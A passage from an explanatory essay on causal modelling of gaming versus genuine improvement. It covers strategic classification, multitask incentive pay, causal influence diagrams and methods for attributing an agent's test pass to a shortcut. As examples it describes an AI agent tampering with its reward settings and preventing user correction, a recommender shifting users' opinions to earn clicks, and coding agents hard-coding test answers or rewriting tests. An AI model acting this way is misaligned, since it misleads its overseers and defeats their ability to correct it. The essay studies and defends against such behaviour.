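*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) uses causal models to define the difference between gaming and improvement. In its main example, a software company screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects, and some applicants respond by contributing more. This is improvement if contributing makes them better engineers, but gaming if skilled people merely tend to contribute more, because the extra contributions then leave the applicants' skill unchanged.

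How people respond depends on what each change costs them. A person with features x chooses the change a that maximises

f(x + a) − c(a; x)

where f is the scoring rule, so that f(x + a) is the person's new score M, and c is the cost of the change. Miller and colleagues treat the response as an intervention that sets the changed features to their new values. A causal model then determines what happens to the target Y. Because people choose the change in light of their original features, the new Y is a counterfactual: what Y would have been for someone who started with features x, had those features been x + a instead. The improvement that a rule produces is the average difference:

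I(f) = E[Y if everyone responds to f] − E[Y if nobody responds]

I(f) is the average effect of exposure to the rule on the target, E[Y(1) − Y(0)]. If I(f) is positive, the rule incentivises improvement, and otherwise it incentivises gaming.

The definition classifies rules, not people. A rule still incentivises improvement if ten people cheat and one improves. A rule that nobody responds to counts as incentivising gaming, which is an odd use of the word, since Miller and colleagues informally describe gaming as a response that changes the score but not the target. They also note that "gaming" usually reflects the viewpoint of whoever runs the system, and they cite research arguing that people can have legitimate reasons to influence decisions about themselves.

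### The same rise in the score, opposite effects on the target

One might expect a rule to be safe if it scores only causes of the target, and unsafe if it scores anything else. Miller and colleagues have an example that shows why this is too simple. In terms of the job applicants, let W be practice, Y skill and M the score on a coding test, with

- W = U_W
- Y = W + U_Y
- M = Y + U_M

The test score is only an effect of skill, and the company scores nothing else. An applicant can change practice by w and the final score by m, at a cost of

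½(C₁₁w² + 2C₁₂wm + C₂₂m²)

C₁₁ and C₂₂ determine how quickly each change becomes expensive. C₁₂ determines how the two interact. If it is negative, raising practice and the score together costs less than the two changes would cost separately, and if it is positive, it costs more. The applicant maximises m minus the cost, which gives two conditions:

- C₁₁w + C₁₂m = 0
- C₁₂w + C₂₂m = 1

The solution is w = −C₁₂/D and m = C₁₁/D, where D = C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂². If C₁₁ and C₂₂ are both 1.25 and C₁₂ is either 0.75 or −0.75, then D = 1.5625 − 0.5625 = 1.

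| | C₁₂ = −0.75 | C₁₂ = +0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in test score | +1.25 | +1.25 |
| Change in practice | +0.75 | −0.75 |
| Change in skill | +0.75 | −0.75 |
| Part of the score change due to skill | +0.75 | −0.75 |
| Part due to test-specific effort | +0.50 | +2.00 |

The causal diagram, the scoring rule, the rise in the score and the applicant's total cost (0.625) are the same in both columns. But the company gets better engineers in one case and worse ones in the other, because cramming for the test has taken time away from practice. Predicting whether people will improve therefore requires knowing the costs of their options as well as the causal diagram.

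A negative C₁₂ does not require anything unusual. Suppose practice w and test-specific effort s have separate costs, ½(pw² + qs²), and both raise the score, so that m = w + s. Substituting s = m − w turns the cost into

½[(p + q)w² − 2qwm + qm²]

Here C₁₂ = −q, which is always negative. The applicant chooses w = 1/p and s = 1/q, and so both improves and games the measure, in proportions that depend on p and q, as in the earlier example with A and B. Improvement turns into harm only when the two kinds of effort compete strongly enough, for example when both need the same evenings.

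*Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) cites a stricter condition from earlier work, that a rule can incentivise improvement only if some way of improving raises the score more per unit of effort than every way of gaming. This condition makes sense when each hour of effort adds a fixed number of points, because people then put all their effort into whatever adds the most points per hour. When extra effort becomes steadily harder, as in the example above, people both improve and game.

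A designer can also change whether people gain more from improving or from gaming the measure. In the model of *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), a firm that expects gaming sets a stricter threshold for selection, which leads both qualified and unqualified people to improve instead of manipulating their features. The paper also finds that a fairness rule that equalises selection rates between groups can weaken a disadvantaged group's incentive to improve if the firm does not consider how people will respond.

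### Designing a good rule requires causal knowledge

Intuition is a poor guide to which rules lead to improvement. For example, Miller and colleagues cite evidence that rewarding punctuality may not raise productivity, even though it seems that it should. They also proved that designing rules that incentivise improvement is at least as hard as discovering causal structure.

Imagine a procedure that takes the joint distribution of all the variables, together with the costs of changing them, and returns a rule with positive I(f), or reports failure if no such rule exists. Suppose we know which variables in a causal diagram have a direct link but not which way the arrows point. We can then use the procedure to find the direction of the link between any two variables, P and Q:

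1. Make Q the target. Let people change P for free, and make every other change cost more than any score could repay.
2. Ask the procedure for a rule that improves Q.
3. If the arrow runs from Q to P, changing P cannot affect Q. No rule works, and the procedure reports failure.
4. If the arrow runs from P to Q, then for each person there is a value of P, which may depend on their other features, such that moving everyone to these values raises the average of Q. A rule that gives a point only to people who move to their value will get everyone to move. A good rule therefore exists, and the procedure has to return one.

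Repeating this for every link reveals the direction of every arrow. The rule in step 4 uses each person's original P, so the proof adds a copy of P that is too hard for anyone to change. The proof assumes that changing a cause can always raise the average of its effect. This is true in a large class of models where each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise. The assumption fails if, for example, Q = εP, where ε is independent of P and averages zero, because P then affects how widely Q varies but not its average.

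Observational data usually cannot determine the direction of a causal arrow, because different causal models can fit the same data, as the first section showed. A procedure that used only such data would give the same answer whether contributions build skill or skill leads to contributions, so it would be wrong in one of the two cases. Anyone who reliably designs good rules must therefore have causal knowledge from another source.

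Some earlier papers seem to avoid the problem by assuming a cost function in which only changes that raise a person's true qualification have a cost. Miller and colleagues show that such a function already contains the causal answer. In a linear model, a feature has a positive effect on the target if raising it has a cost, a negative effect if lowering it has a cost, and no effect if neither does.

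Miller and colleagues say the theorem is not a hardness result as such, because causal modelling faces only its usual obstacles here. The theorem concerns a procedure that works for every target and every set of costs, but an employer with one coding test needs an answer only for that test. A randomised trial that also recorded skill could provide it.

### Learning from people's responses

Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2021) found in *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* that people's attempts to raise their scores can be useful. When people change their features, they carry out interventions, and someone who observes the results can learn which features affect the target.

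In this model, Y is a weighted sum of a person's features plus noise. The true weights are unknown, and a decision-maker publishes estimates of them. Each person has a limited budget and spends it on the one feature that adds the most points per unit of budget. The decision-maker then observes the changed features and the resulting Y, and from time to time refits the weights to all the data so far.

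They illustrate the idea with university admissions. Suppose past records contain applicants' school grades and the make of car their parents drove to the visit day. Both predict success at university, but only grades affect it. In the extreme case, the two features are always equal on some common scale, and success equals grades plus noise. A rule that puts half the weight on each feature then predicts as well as one that uses grades alone. But if the university adopts it, applicants may find it easier to rent a better car than to study. When they raise the car feature by one point, the rule predicts half a point more success, but they do no better at university. As the university refits the rule on more such cases, the weight on cars falls towards zero, and applicants have to study to raise their scores.

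Bechavod and colleagues proved that the estimated weights approach the true ones for every feature that enough people have changed. The process can get stuck when nobody changes a feature. Suppose there are two features with true weights of 1 and 2, everyone starts at zero on both, and each person can raise only one of them, by one point. If the first published rule gives the first feature more weight, everyone raises that one, and Y is always 1. These data fit a weight of 1 on the first feature and any weight on the second. A common way to break such ties is to choose the smallest weights, which gives 1 and 0. Everyone then raises the first feature again, and nobody finds out that the second is worth twice as much.

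They solve this by breaking ties the other way, putting a large weight on something that nobody has tried yet. People then try it, and the decision-maker learns its true weight. After doing this for every feature, the decision-maker can estimate all the weights accurately. The method can be wasteful, since a university might have to reward expensive cars for a year to learn that they don't matter.

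This does not contradict Miller and colleagues, because the causal knowledge comes from people's interventions. Those interventions have to be real changes. Cheating in an exam does not affect mastery, so we learn nothing from it about the value of studying. Changing one feature must also not affect the others. The model leaves out hidden confounders. If rich families can more easily rent expensive cars, and wealth also helps students at university, cars may keep a positive weight even though they have no effect on how students perform.

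### When nobody can measure part of the target

The university in this example eventually observes Y, but an employer may never observe some of what it wants. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied this problem using the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication in favour of the basic skills tested.

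Let t₁ be a teacher's effort on basic skills, which the tests measure with some noise, and let t₂ be effort on higher-order thinking, which nobody can measure. The school pays a fixed wage plus b for each point of the test score. Teachers are willing to do some of both kinds of teaching without extra pay, and C₁₂ again determines whether more of one makes the other cheaper or more expensive. If a higher b leads a teacher to raise t₁ by one unit, t₂ changes by −C₁₂/C₂₂. The best value of b is

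b = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the school of one more unit of each kind of teaching. The numerator is the value of an extra unit of t₁, including its side effect on t₂. The denominator reduces b when scores are noisy (large σ²) and teachers dislike risk (large r), because noise makes their pay unpredictable.

With the costs from the coding-test example, C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.6 if test preparation and higher-order teaching compete, and −0.6 if they support each other. Suppose both kinds of teaching are equally valuable, with B₁ = B₂ = 1, and scores have no noise. If the two compete, each extra unit of test preparation displaces 0.6 units of higher-order teaching, and the best b is 0.4. If they support each other, the best b is 1.6. If they compete and higher-order thinking is worth more than 1.67 times as much as basic skills, the best b is negative,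 so the school would gain by paying teachers less for higher scores. In practice, the school would do better to pay nothing for scores, because teachers could easily lower them on purpose.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also give conditions under which a fixed wage is best even when the measured result is valuable and the worker does not mind risk. In their example, a building contractor divides attention between finishing on time, which the customer can measure, and care and courtesy, which the customer can't. The contractor minds only how much attention the job takes in total, and is happy to supply some without extra pay. The job is worthless if done without any care. Any bonus for punctuality would then lead the contractor to put all their attention into finishing on time. With a fixed wage, the contractor is willing to divide their attention as the customer prefers, because every division suits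 them equally. Real contractors are unlikely to switch so completely, but even milder competition between the tasks for attention reduces the best bonus.

An employer can also leave the pay formula alone and change the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the hard-to-measure tasks to another. A school could pay one teacher by results for basic skills and another a fixed salary for everything else, so that neither has a reason to neglect one part of the job for the other.

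Their theory fits some observed patterns. In the fast-food industry, franchisees kept at least 90% of each extra dollar of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit incentives. A franchisee owns the restaurant's long-term value and so has a reason to protect it, whereas a manager paid by sales might neglect it. This is only indirect evidence, because the two groups may differ in other ways. To use the formula for b, the employer must also know how the tasks interact in the worker's costs and what each task is worth. This includes the kind of causal knowledge that Miller and colleagues show a designer needs.

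### Causal influence diagrams

The people in these models decide what to do by comparing the rewards and costs of their options. Developers of AI systems have a similar question about systems that they train to maximise a score: which parts of the world would such a system have a reason to change? Causal influence diagrams help to answer it. They are causal diagrams with two special kinds of node:

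- A **decision node** stands for the agent's choice. Arrows into it show what the agent can observe when it chooses.
- A **utility node** stands for what the agent maximises. Here that is the score M, which may differ from the target Y.

All other nodes are ordinary variables. A policy is a rule for choosing the decision from the observations, and an optimal policy maximizes the average of M.

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a lecturer who decides whether to put a lecture online, which affects attendance and test results. The lecturer would benefit from controlling student illness, but the decision does not affect it. To isolate the decision's effect on test results through attendance, one can ask what the results would be if the lecture stayed offline but attendance were what it would have been with the lecture online. This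 is a nested counterfactual, because the value given to attendance is itself the result of a hypothetical intervention.

Let X be any variable and let X_t be the value it would have if the decision were t. Then M_{X_t} is the score that would result if X had that value while the decision stayed as it was in every other respect. Everitt and colleagues define an **instrumental control incentive** on X to exist, given what the agent observes, if under every optimal policy there is some alternative decision t for which

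E[M_{X_t}] ≠ E[M]

In other words, the effect of the decision on X matters to the score. Everitt and colleagues proved a simple test for whether a diagram allows such an incentive. It does if and only if there is a path along the arrows from the decision through X to the utility node:

decision → … → X → … → score

If there is no such path, no model with that diagram has the incentive. If there is a path, at least one model does, but the model that describes the actual system might not, so a path is only a reason to investigate further.

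### A recommender that can change its users' opinions

Besides a direct arrow from posts to clicks, the diagram for the recommender in the first section has the path

posts → later opinions → clicks

so it allows an instrumental control incentive on opinions. Let T = 1 if the system shows polarising posts and 0 if it shows ordinary ones, and suppose polarising posts shift opinions from X = 0 to X = 1. The number of clicks per hundred posts is

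M = 20 − 2T + 5X

Users like polarising posts slightly less than ordinary ones, but the posts shift users' opinions in a way that makes them easier to attract. Ordinary posts get 20 clicks. Polarising posts lose 2 clicks because users like them less and gain 5 because opinions shift, for a total of 23, so the best policy is to polarise. If polarising posts left opinions as they would have been with ordinary posts, they would get only 18 clicks. The 5-click difference means there is an incentive to shift opinions. In this example it is the only reason to polarise, since 18 clicks is fewer than the 20 from ordinary posts.

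Carey and colleagues point out that the path needs two arrows. Designers can remove the arrow from later opinions to the score by rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. They can do little about the arrow from posts to opinions, because reading changes people's minds. In the example, removing the arrow to the score fixes X at 0 in the score's formula, so polarising posts earn 18 and ordinary posts earn 20. The system still scores higher by showing posts that suit the user.

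The prediction must not include the effect of earlier posts on the user's opinions, or it will restore the effect that removing the arrow was meant to eliminate. Carey and colleagues suggest training the prediction model on data in which each user saw only one post. They also warn that removing an incentive on one variable may achieve little if another variable acts as a proxy for it. For example, if shifted opinions are correlated with a longer reading history, a system with an incentive to lengthen the history might make the same choices as before.

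Removing the incentive also does not guarantee that opinions stay the same. Suppose users liked polarising posts slightly more, so that the formula contained +2T instead of −2T. The system would then choose polarising posts even under the new score, because they would earn 22 instead of 20, and opinions would shift as a side effect. An instrumental control incentive covers only changes that help raise the score, and the best policy can change other things too.

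### An agent that can change its own reward

An agent might also raise its score by interfering with the process that calculates the score. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of tampering. An agent can change the reward function, the program that calculates the reward, or corrupt the information that this program receives. Exploiting a badly designed reward function without interfering with it is gaming, not tampering. For example, a coding agent that writes code to handle only the tested cases is gaming the tests, one that rewrites the tests is changing the reward function, and one that feeds false results into the scoring program is corrupting its input.

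Their main example is a small grid in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds there and no rocks, so the intended reward is the number of diamonds minus the number of rocks. The actual reward depends on two settings, one for each kind of object. They start wrong, with +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds, and the user corrects them if the agent passes by. The agent can also flip each setting by standing on a particular square. An agent that maximises its total reward will set both to +1 and push both kinds of object into the goal area. With one rock and one diamond there, it gets a reward of 2 at every step, while the intended reward is 0.

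The incentive comes from the path

action → later settings → reward

whereas the designers want the agent to earn its reward through the path action → state of the grid → reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues analyse several ways of removing the unwanted path:

| Remedy | Arrow it removes | What the best policy does in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Judge future states by the present settings | later settings → reward | avoids the user and collects rocks |
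| Also plan as if later actions will follow the present settings | later settings → later actions | lets the user correct the settings and collects diamonds |
| Learn directly what the user intends | settings → reward | visits the user to learn the intended reward, then collects diamonds |
| Use the settings that a fixed safe policy would have led to | actual settings → reward | predicts the corrected settings and collects diamonds |

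The first remedy stops the agent from wanting a more generous reward function, but it creates a reason to protect the present one. The agent's later actions will still follow whatever the settings are then, so a correction by the user would lead its later self to collect diamonds, which are worthless by its present standard. The remaining path is

action → later settings → later actions → later state → reward

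If the agent also plans as though its present settings will determine its later actions, this path disappears, and the agent has no reason to prevent the correction or to cause it.

An agent that learns directly what the user intends treats the user's corrections as evidence about those intentions, which its actions cannot change. It may still seek more evidence, which is usually good but could lead it to interrogate the user by force. It also needs a correct model of how the user's behaviour relates to the user's intentions, and without one it might ignore a correction it should accept. The remedy based on a safe policy avoids this problem, but the agent then has to predict what would have happened under a policy it did not follow. It might also ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy.

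Corrupting the input involves a different path:

action → how the camera shows the world → observations → reward

In another version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera. One remedy is to calculate the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world, which removes the direct arrow from observations to reward. An agent that taped up the pictures can know that they are not diamonds. But observations still influence beliefs, so this works only if the beliefs track progress on the task and the reward function interprets them correctly. Another remedy keeps all the arrows but bases the reward on the full history of actions and observations, and gives it only if that history shows the task being done properly. Such a reward function exists whenever some fixed plan reliably completes the task, but writing it could be as hard as programming the plan directly.

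None of these remedies would stop a coding agent from writing special cases to pass its tests, because that raises the score without tampering with the reward process. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues say that preventing tampering still leaves the problem of specifying a good reward.

### What the diagrams take for granted

The analysis can be wrong if the causal diagram is wrong. Everitt and colleagues argue that this is less of a problem for designed systems, because the design determines many of the arrows. For example, a developer can check whether a coding agent has permission to edit the test file. But the design doesn't determine whether posts change people's opinions, so the developer would have to find that out by experiment.

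Arrows missing from a causal diagram are easy to overlook. The remedies in the table assume that the reward settings affect the world only through the agent's actions. That assumption fails if other people can see the settings, because an agent might then change them to persuade others that it will cooperate. Some of the remedies also assume that the settings carry no information about how the world works. If they do, an agent might change them just to learn from the user's reaction.

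A diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is. In the recommender example, the path through opinions is the same whether shifted opinions add 5 clicks or 0.05, although only the larger number would make polarising posts worthwhile. Comparing incentives still requires knowing how much effort each option takes and how much it adds to the score.

The definition of an instrumental control incentive also refers to optimal policies, and real agents often fall short of them. Carey and colleagues assume only that the agent is "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals. A system that has never discovered how to tamper with its reward may behave well despite the incentive, until it learns how through further training or a more capable successor finds a way. Conversely, a system may keep behaving in ways an earlier reward favoured even after the designers remove the incentive. Experiments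 are therefore needed to find out whether a trained model responds to what its grader rewards.

Podimata reports that standard methods for strategic classification can also be brittle when people do not respond exactly as the theory assumes. People seldom know the full scoring rule, and some misjudge how much each feature counts, so they make larger or smaller changes than they need. In the coding-test example, an applicant who wrongly believed that only practice could raise the score would practise and improve even if cramming took less effort. If applicants later learnt that cramming also worked, they could start gaming the test even though neither the scoring rule nor the effort required had changed.

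## What produced one particular high score?

Incentives help predict what agents will tend to do, but a developer looking at one suspicious result wants to know why this program passed. Philosophers call the cause of a particular event its actual cause, to separate it from general claims such as "smoking causes lung cancer". Lawyers usually look for it with the but-for test, which counts A as a cause of B if B would not have happened without A. The leap-year question in the first section was about an actual cause, and removing the special-case code was enough to answer it. The test fails when an agent has done two things that would each have been enough to pass.

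### Two ways to pass the same test

Suppose a coding agent writes a correct function and also hard-codes a table of answers to the visible tests. For each input, the program prints both the computed answer and the stored one, and the checker passes the program if either is right. Let F = 1 if the function is present, H = 1 if the table is present, and M = 1 if the program passes. Then M = 1 whenever F = 1 or H = 1.

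If we delete either the table or the function, the program still passes because of the other. By the but-for test, neither is a cause of the pass, yet the program would fail if we deleted both. The pass is overdetermined, meaning that two factors are present and either would have been enough.

If the program instead looks in the table first and returns any stored answer it finds, the function runs only on inputs that the table lacks, so it never runs on the visible tests. Deleting either component still leaves a program that passes, so the but-for test again finds no cause. But this time the stored answers plainly produced the pass, and the function was an unused backup. Philosophers call this pre-emption. In their standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy's hadn't, but most people would say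 that Suzy broke it.

The but-for answer is still useful to a developer deciding whether to ship the program, because a program that passes without its table contains a function that works on those inputs. The original pass was no evidence that the function works, because the test never ran it.

### The Halpern–Pearl definitions

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl repair the but-for test by applying it under specified conditions. All versions of their definition have three parts. A factor, or a set of factors, is an actual cause of the pass if:

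1. The factor and the pass both occurred.
2. Changing the factor would have made the program fail, possibly with some other variables held at chosen values.
3. No smaller set of factors meets the first two conditions. Otherwise "hard-coding the answers and adding a comment" would count as a cause.

The versions differ on which values part 2 allows for the held variables. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2005) allows values that did not actually occur, but adds a test. With the factor back in place, the program must still pass when any of the held variables take their chosen values and any of the remaining variables return to their actual values. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) drops this test and allows variables to be held only at their actual values.

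The 2005 and 2015 versions treat the program that prints both answers differently. The 2005 version lets us suppose that the function is absent. The score then depends on the table, and the program passes whenever the table is present, so the table is a cause. The function is a cause by the same reasoning. The 2015 version lets us hold the function fixed only as it actually is, present, and deleting the table then changes nothing. The program fails only if both are deleted, so the pair is the cause, and the table and the function are each part of a cause.

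For the program that checks the table first, the model needs two more variables. Let R_H = 1 if the program returns a stored answer and R_F = 1 if it returns the function's answer:

- R_H = H
- R_F = 1 if F = 1 and R_H = 0
- M = 1 if R_H = 1 or R_F = 1

In the actual run, R_H was 1 and R_F was 0. Under the 2015 version, we hold R_F at 0 and delete the table. The program then returns nothing and fails, so the table is a cause. If we delete the function instead, the program still returns the stored answer, no matter which other variables we hold at their actual values, so the function is not a cause.

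The 2005 version gives the same result. The table is a cause for the same reason as before, but the function fails the further test. The score depends on the function only if we imagine the table absent, and the program then passes only because R_F has changed from 0 to 1. If we put R_F back to 0, the program fails even with the function present.

| Program | Component | But-for test | 2005 version | 2015 version |
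|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prints both answers | Table | not a cause | cause | part of a cause |
| Prints both answers | Function | not a cause | cause | part of a cause |
| Checks the table first | Table | not a cause | cause | cause |
| Checks the table first | Function | not a cause | not a cause | not a cause |

The distinction between a cause and part of a cause can show whether the program needed both components or just one of them. Suppose the table covered half the tests and the function could handle only the other half, so the program needed both for full marks. Every version, like the but-for test, would call each component a cause. The 2005 version also calls each one a cause when either alone would have been enough, whereas the 2015 version then calls each one only part of a cause. Halpern regards this distinction as arguably an advantage of the 2015 version, but also sees some advantage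 in calling each component a cause outright.

The 2005 version was itself a repair. Suppose the agent writes a table of answers but leaves the lookup switched off, and the program passes because its function is correct. The original version, from 2001, makes the unused table a cause, because the score would depend on it if the lookup were on and the function were absent. The 2005 version also requires the program to pass if only one of those imagined changes happens. With the function absent and the lookup still off, it fails, so the unused table is not a cause. (Hopkins and Pearl's original example had a loaded gun that nobody fired.)

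### Does the verdict depend on who draws the model?

The main objection to these definitions is that what counts as a cause can change with the variables we include in the model, even if everyone agrees on the facts. If we leave out R_H and R_F, the program that checks the table first has the same equation as the program that prints both answers. The function then counts as a cause under the 2005 version and as part of a cause under the 2015 version, although it never ran.

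Extra variables can also change the verdict on the program that prints both answers. Suppose we add a variable B that equals 1 if the function is present without the table, and write the score as M = 1 if H = 1 or B = 1. The program passes in the same circumstances as before. But B was actually 0, and if we hold it there and delete the table, the program fails. The table is now a full cause, and the function is no longer part of one. Someone could therefore choose variables to blame the table or to excuse it.

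Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, proved that the problem can get much worse under the 2005 version. Suppose the program's file begins with a comment that has no effect on the score. We then add a variable for a style checker that is normally off but, if on, would fail any file without a comment. The comment now counts as a cause of the pass, because the score would depend on it if the checker were on, even though nothing in the earlier model was wrong. Adding another variable can reverse this verdict, adding one more can restore it, and the alternation can continue indefinitely.

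Halpern and Pearl reply that dependence on the model is a feature of their approach, and that people who disagree about a cause should argue about which model better describes what happened, as lawyers already do. If two people fired at a victim, a lawyer might present evidence of which side the bullet entered from to show whose shot was fatal. A model of pre-emption likewise needs a variable whose value depends on which process produced the result. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) suggests, as an intuition and without proof, that adding variables changes the verdict about a cause only if it creates new causal paths. R_H and R_F add such a path, by which the table stops the function from running.

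Halpern's other reply is to rank situations by how normal they are. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, had already concluded that the equations alone do not settle what counts as a cause. With a ranking, part 2 of the definition may use only situations at least as normal as the actual one, so a style checker that is usually off no longer makes the comment a cause. Halpern proved that adding variables cannot turn a single factor from a non-cause into a cause if it is abnormal for those variables to take values other than those their equations give them. Adding them can still turn a cause into a non-cause, as R_H and R_F did for the function. Halpern admits that the assumption is strong, and someone still has to decide what is normal, which is hard to do for a new kind of agent with few settled habits.

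The objection is less damaging for software than for most other things. We can check a log of which lines ran to see whether the program returned the stored answer or the computed one, so a model that omits this describes the run poorly. For the program that prints both answers, we can't use a log to choose between "cause" and "part of a cause", but the choice seems to make no practical difference.

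### The probability that a pass needed the shortcut

These definitions assume that we know the equations and everything relevant about the case. Usually we know only how often runs pass under different conditions. Pearl's *Probabilities of causation* defines two quantities for this situation. Let T = 1 if a shortcut, such as readable test answers, is available to the agent, and T = 0 if it is blocked. As before, M(1) and M(0) are the results the same run would have with and without the shortcut.

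- The **probability of necessity** is P(M(0) = 0 | T = 1, M = 1). Among runs that passed with the shortcut available, it is the share that would have failed without it.
- The **probability of sufficiency** is P(M(1) = 1 | T = 0, M = 0). Among runs that failed with the shortcut blocked, it is the share that would have passed with it.

The chance that a cause was necessary for an outcome can be very different from the chance that it would be enough to produce one. Pearl used figures on children in southern Utah exposed to fallout from nuclear tests in Nevada. Assuming no confounding, and that radiation never prevented a leukaemia death, there was a 37.5% chance that a child who died of leukaemia after high exposure would not have died of it after low exposure. But high exposure would have killed fewer than 2 in 10,000 of the children who had low exposure and survived.

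Suppose now that a developer randomly blocks the shortcut in half of a large set of runs. With the shortcut available, 80% of runs pass, and with it blocked, 50% do. What is the chance that a run which passed with the shortcut available needed it? The difference of 30 points does not answer this, because it is an average over all runs. Let x be the share of runs that would pass only if the shortcut were blocked. The two pass rates then fix the size of every other group:

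- pass only with the shortcut: 0.3 + x
- pass either way: 0.5 − x
- fail either way: 0.2 − x

No share can be negative, so x lies between 0 and 0.2. The probability of necessity, (0.3 + x)/0.8, therefore lies between 0.375 and 0.625, and the probability of sufficiency, (0.3 + x)/0.5, lies between 0.6 and 1. Tian and Pearl (2013) proved in *Probabilities of Causation* that such limits are sharp, meaning that for each value between them, some causal model with that value fits the data, so more runs would not narrow either range.

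Under the assumption Pearl calls monotonicity, the shortcut never causes a failure, so x is 0 and the probability of necessity is exactly 0.375. This assumption can easily be false for a coding agent. An agent that finds the answers may skip the sound work and copy one incorrectly, even though it would have passed without seeing them.

Courts often ask whether a cause was "more probable than not". The data in this example are not enough to determine whether the shortcut meets that standard for the passing runs, because the range includes 0.5. The lower limit would exceed 0.5 if the pass rate with the shortcut were more than twice the rate without it. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often used this doubling as their standard of proof for harm, and that it is cautious because the true probability may be higher than the lower limit.

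### When people or agents choose the shortcut

Records of what people chose for themselves can add information that a randomised experiment lacks. Tian and Pearl invent a lawsuit over a patient who chose to take a drug and died. In a randomised trial, 16 of every 1,000 people given the drug die, compared with 14 of every 1,000 not given it. If the drug never prevents a death, only 2 of the 16 deaths would not have happened without it, a probability of 0.125.

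But there are also records of 2,000 people who chose for themselves whether to take the drug. Of the 1,000 who took it, 2 died, and of the 1,000 who did not, 28 died. The trial implies that 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if nobody had taken the drug. The 28 non-users who died account for all of them. Both of the users who died would therefore have lived without the drug, and the probability of necessity is 1.

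The argument holds only if the trial and the records describe the same population, and Tian and Pearl contrived the figures to make the result extreme. Still, something similar could happen with coding agents. If an agent uses a shortcut only when it is stuck, the passes where it used the shortcut will have depended on it more often than a randomised comparison suggests.

Shu and Li's *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (2026) proves formulas for the tightest possible limits when treatments and outcomes have any finite number of levels, so a score no longer has to be reduced to pass or fail. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows that even incomplete knowledge of the causal diagram can narrow the range.

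The probability of necessity is the probability of but-for causation, so like the but-for test, it misses a cause when another cause would have produced the same result. Pearl gives the example of two accurate riflemen who both fire at a prisoner on a captain's signal. For either man's shot, the probability of necessity is 0 and the probability of sufficiency is 1. The values are the same for a table of answers in a program that also contains a correct function, even when the program checks the table first, so neither probability is enough to determine which component actually produced the pass.

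### Replaying a program

A developer can often run the counterfactual on a finished program instead of estimating it. If the program is deterministic, so that the same inputs and starting conditions always give the same output, the developer can delete the table, restore those conditions and rerun the same tests. The result is exactly what this program would have scored without the table. No unobserved x can distort the comparison, because the rerun keeps every background condition the same.

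This works only if the replay restores everything, including the clock, any random seeds and any files that an earlier run changed. A sensible check is to replay the unmodified program first. If its score changes, the replay has not restored everything.

Removing one component at a time still does not detect overdetermination. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes the usual calculation, which subtracts the score without a component from the actual score. That difference is zero for both the table and the function, so the developer also has to run the program with both removed. With n components, there are 2ⁿ combinations to try.

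A Shapley value summarises such results by averaging what a component adds to the score over every possible order of adding the components. The table and the function each get half the credit, because whichever is added first adds the whole pass. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) estimates Shapley values to divide credit between interacting steps of an agent's run. But Shapley values cannot reveal pre-emption. The program that checks the table first passes with the same combinations of components, so its unused function also gets half the credit. To find out which component produced the pass, the developer can look at a log, or apply the 2015 definition by deleting the table while preventing the function from running as a backup.

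Deleting the table from the finished program is also a different intervention from hiding the answers from the agent before it starts. If the answers had been hidden, the agent might have written a better function or a worse one, and finding out requires rerunning the agent without them.

### Replaying an agent that samples its outputs

A language model normally produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each at random from a probability distribution, so replaying an agent from the same step can give a different continuation each time. *Causal Agent Replay* treats the result of an intervention as a distribution of outcomes, and points out that redoing one step also makes every later random choice again. A changed score may come from those later choices.

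Comparison runs are therefore essential. *CausalFlow* (2026) examines failed runs by trying several replacements for a step and re-running the later steps after each one. It counts the step as a cause of the failure if at least one re-run succeeds. But if the later steps are random and succeed half the time whatever the replacement, at least one of five re-runs will succeed 97% of the time, so the method would nearly always count an irrelevant step as a cause. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) guards against this with ReplayRCA, which pairs each changed action with a placebo, a replay that restores the same state and repeats the original action.

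Many attributions of cause are made without replaying the run. According to *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026), researchers often define the cause of a failure as the step whose correction would have changed the outcome, then have a person or a language model identify that step by reading the transcript. One project labelled more than 3,100 runs without resuming any from an intermediate point. Another found that poor verification, a supposed type of failure, was also common in successful runs. Similarly, a reader who finds a hard-coded table in a transcript has found a possible cause of the pass, but does not yet know whether the program used the table or needed it to pass.

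Even unlimited replays leave some uncertainty about one past run. Suppose an agent passed after using a shortcut, and the developer repeatedly replays the run from just before it did so. 80% of replays pass with the shortcut available, and 50% pass with it blocked. These rates match those in the randomised experiment, so the probability that the original pass needed the shortcut is again between 0.375 and 0.625. The replays hold the task and the agent's earlier work fixed, but they do not show whether the random draws that led to the original pass would still have led to a pass with the shortcut blocked.

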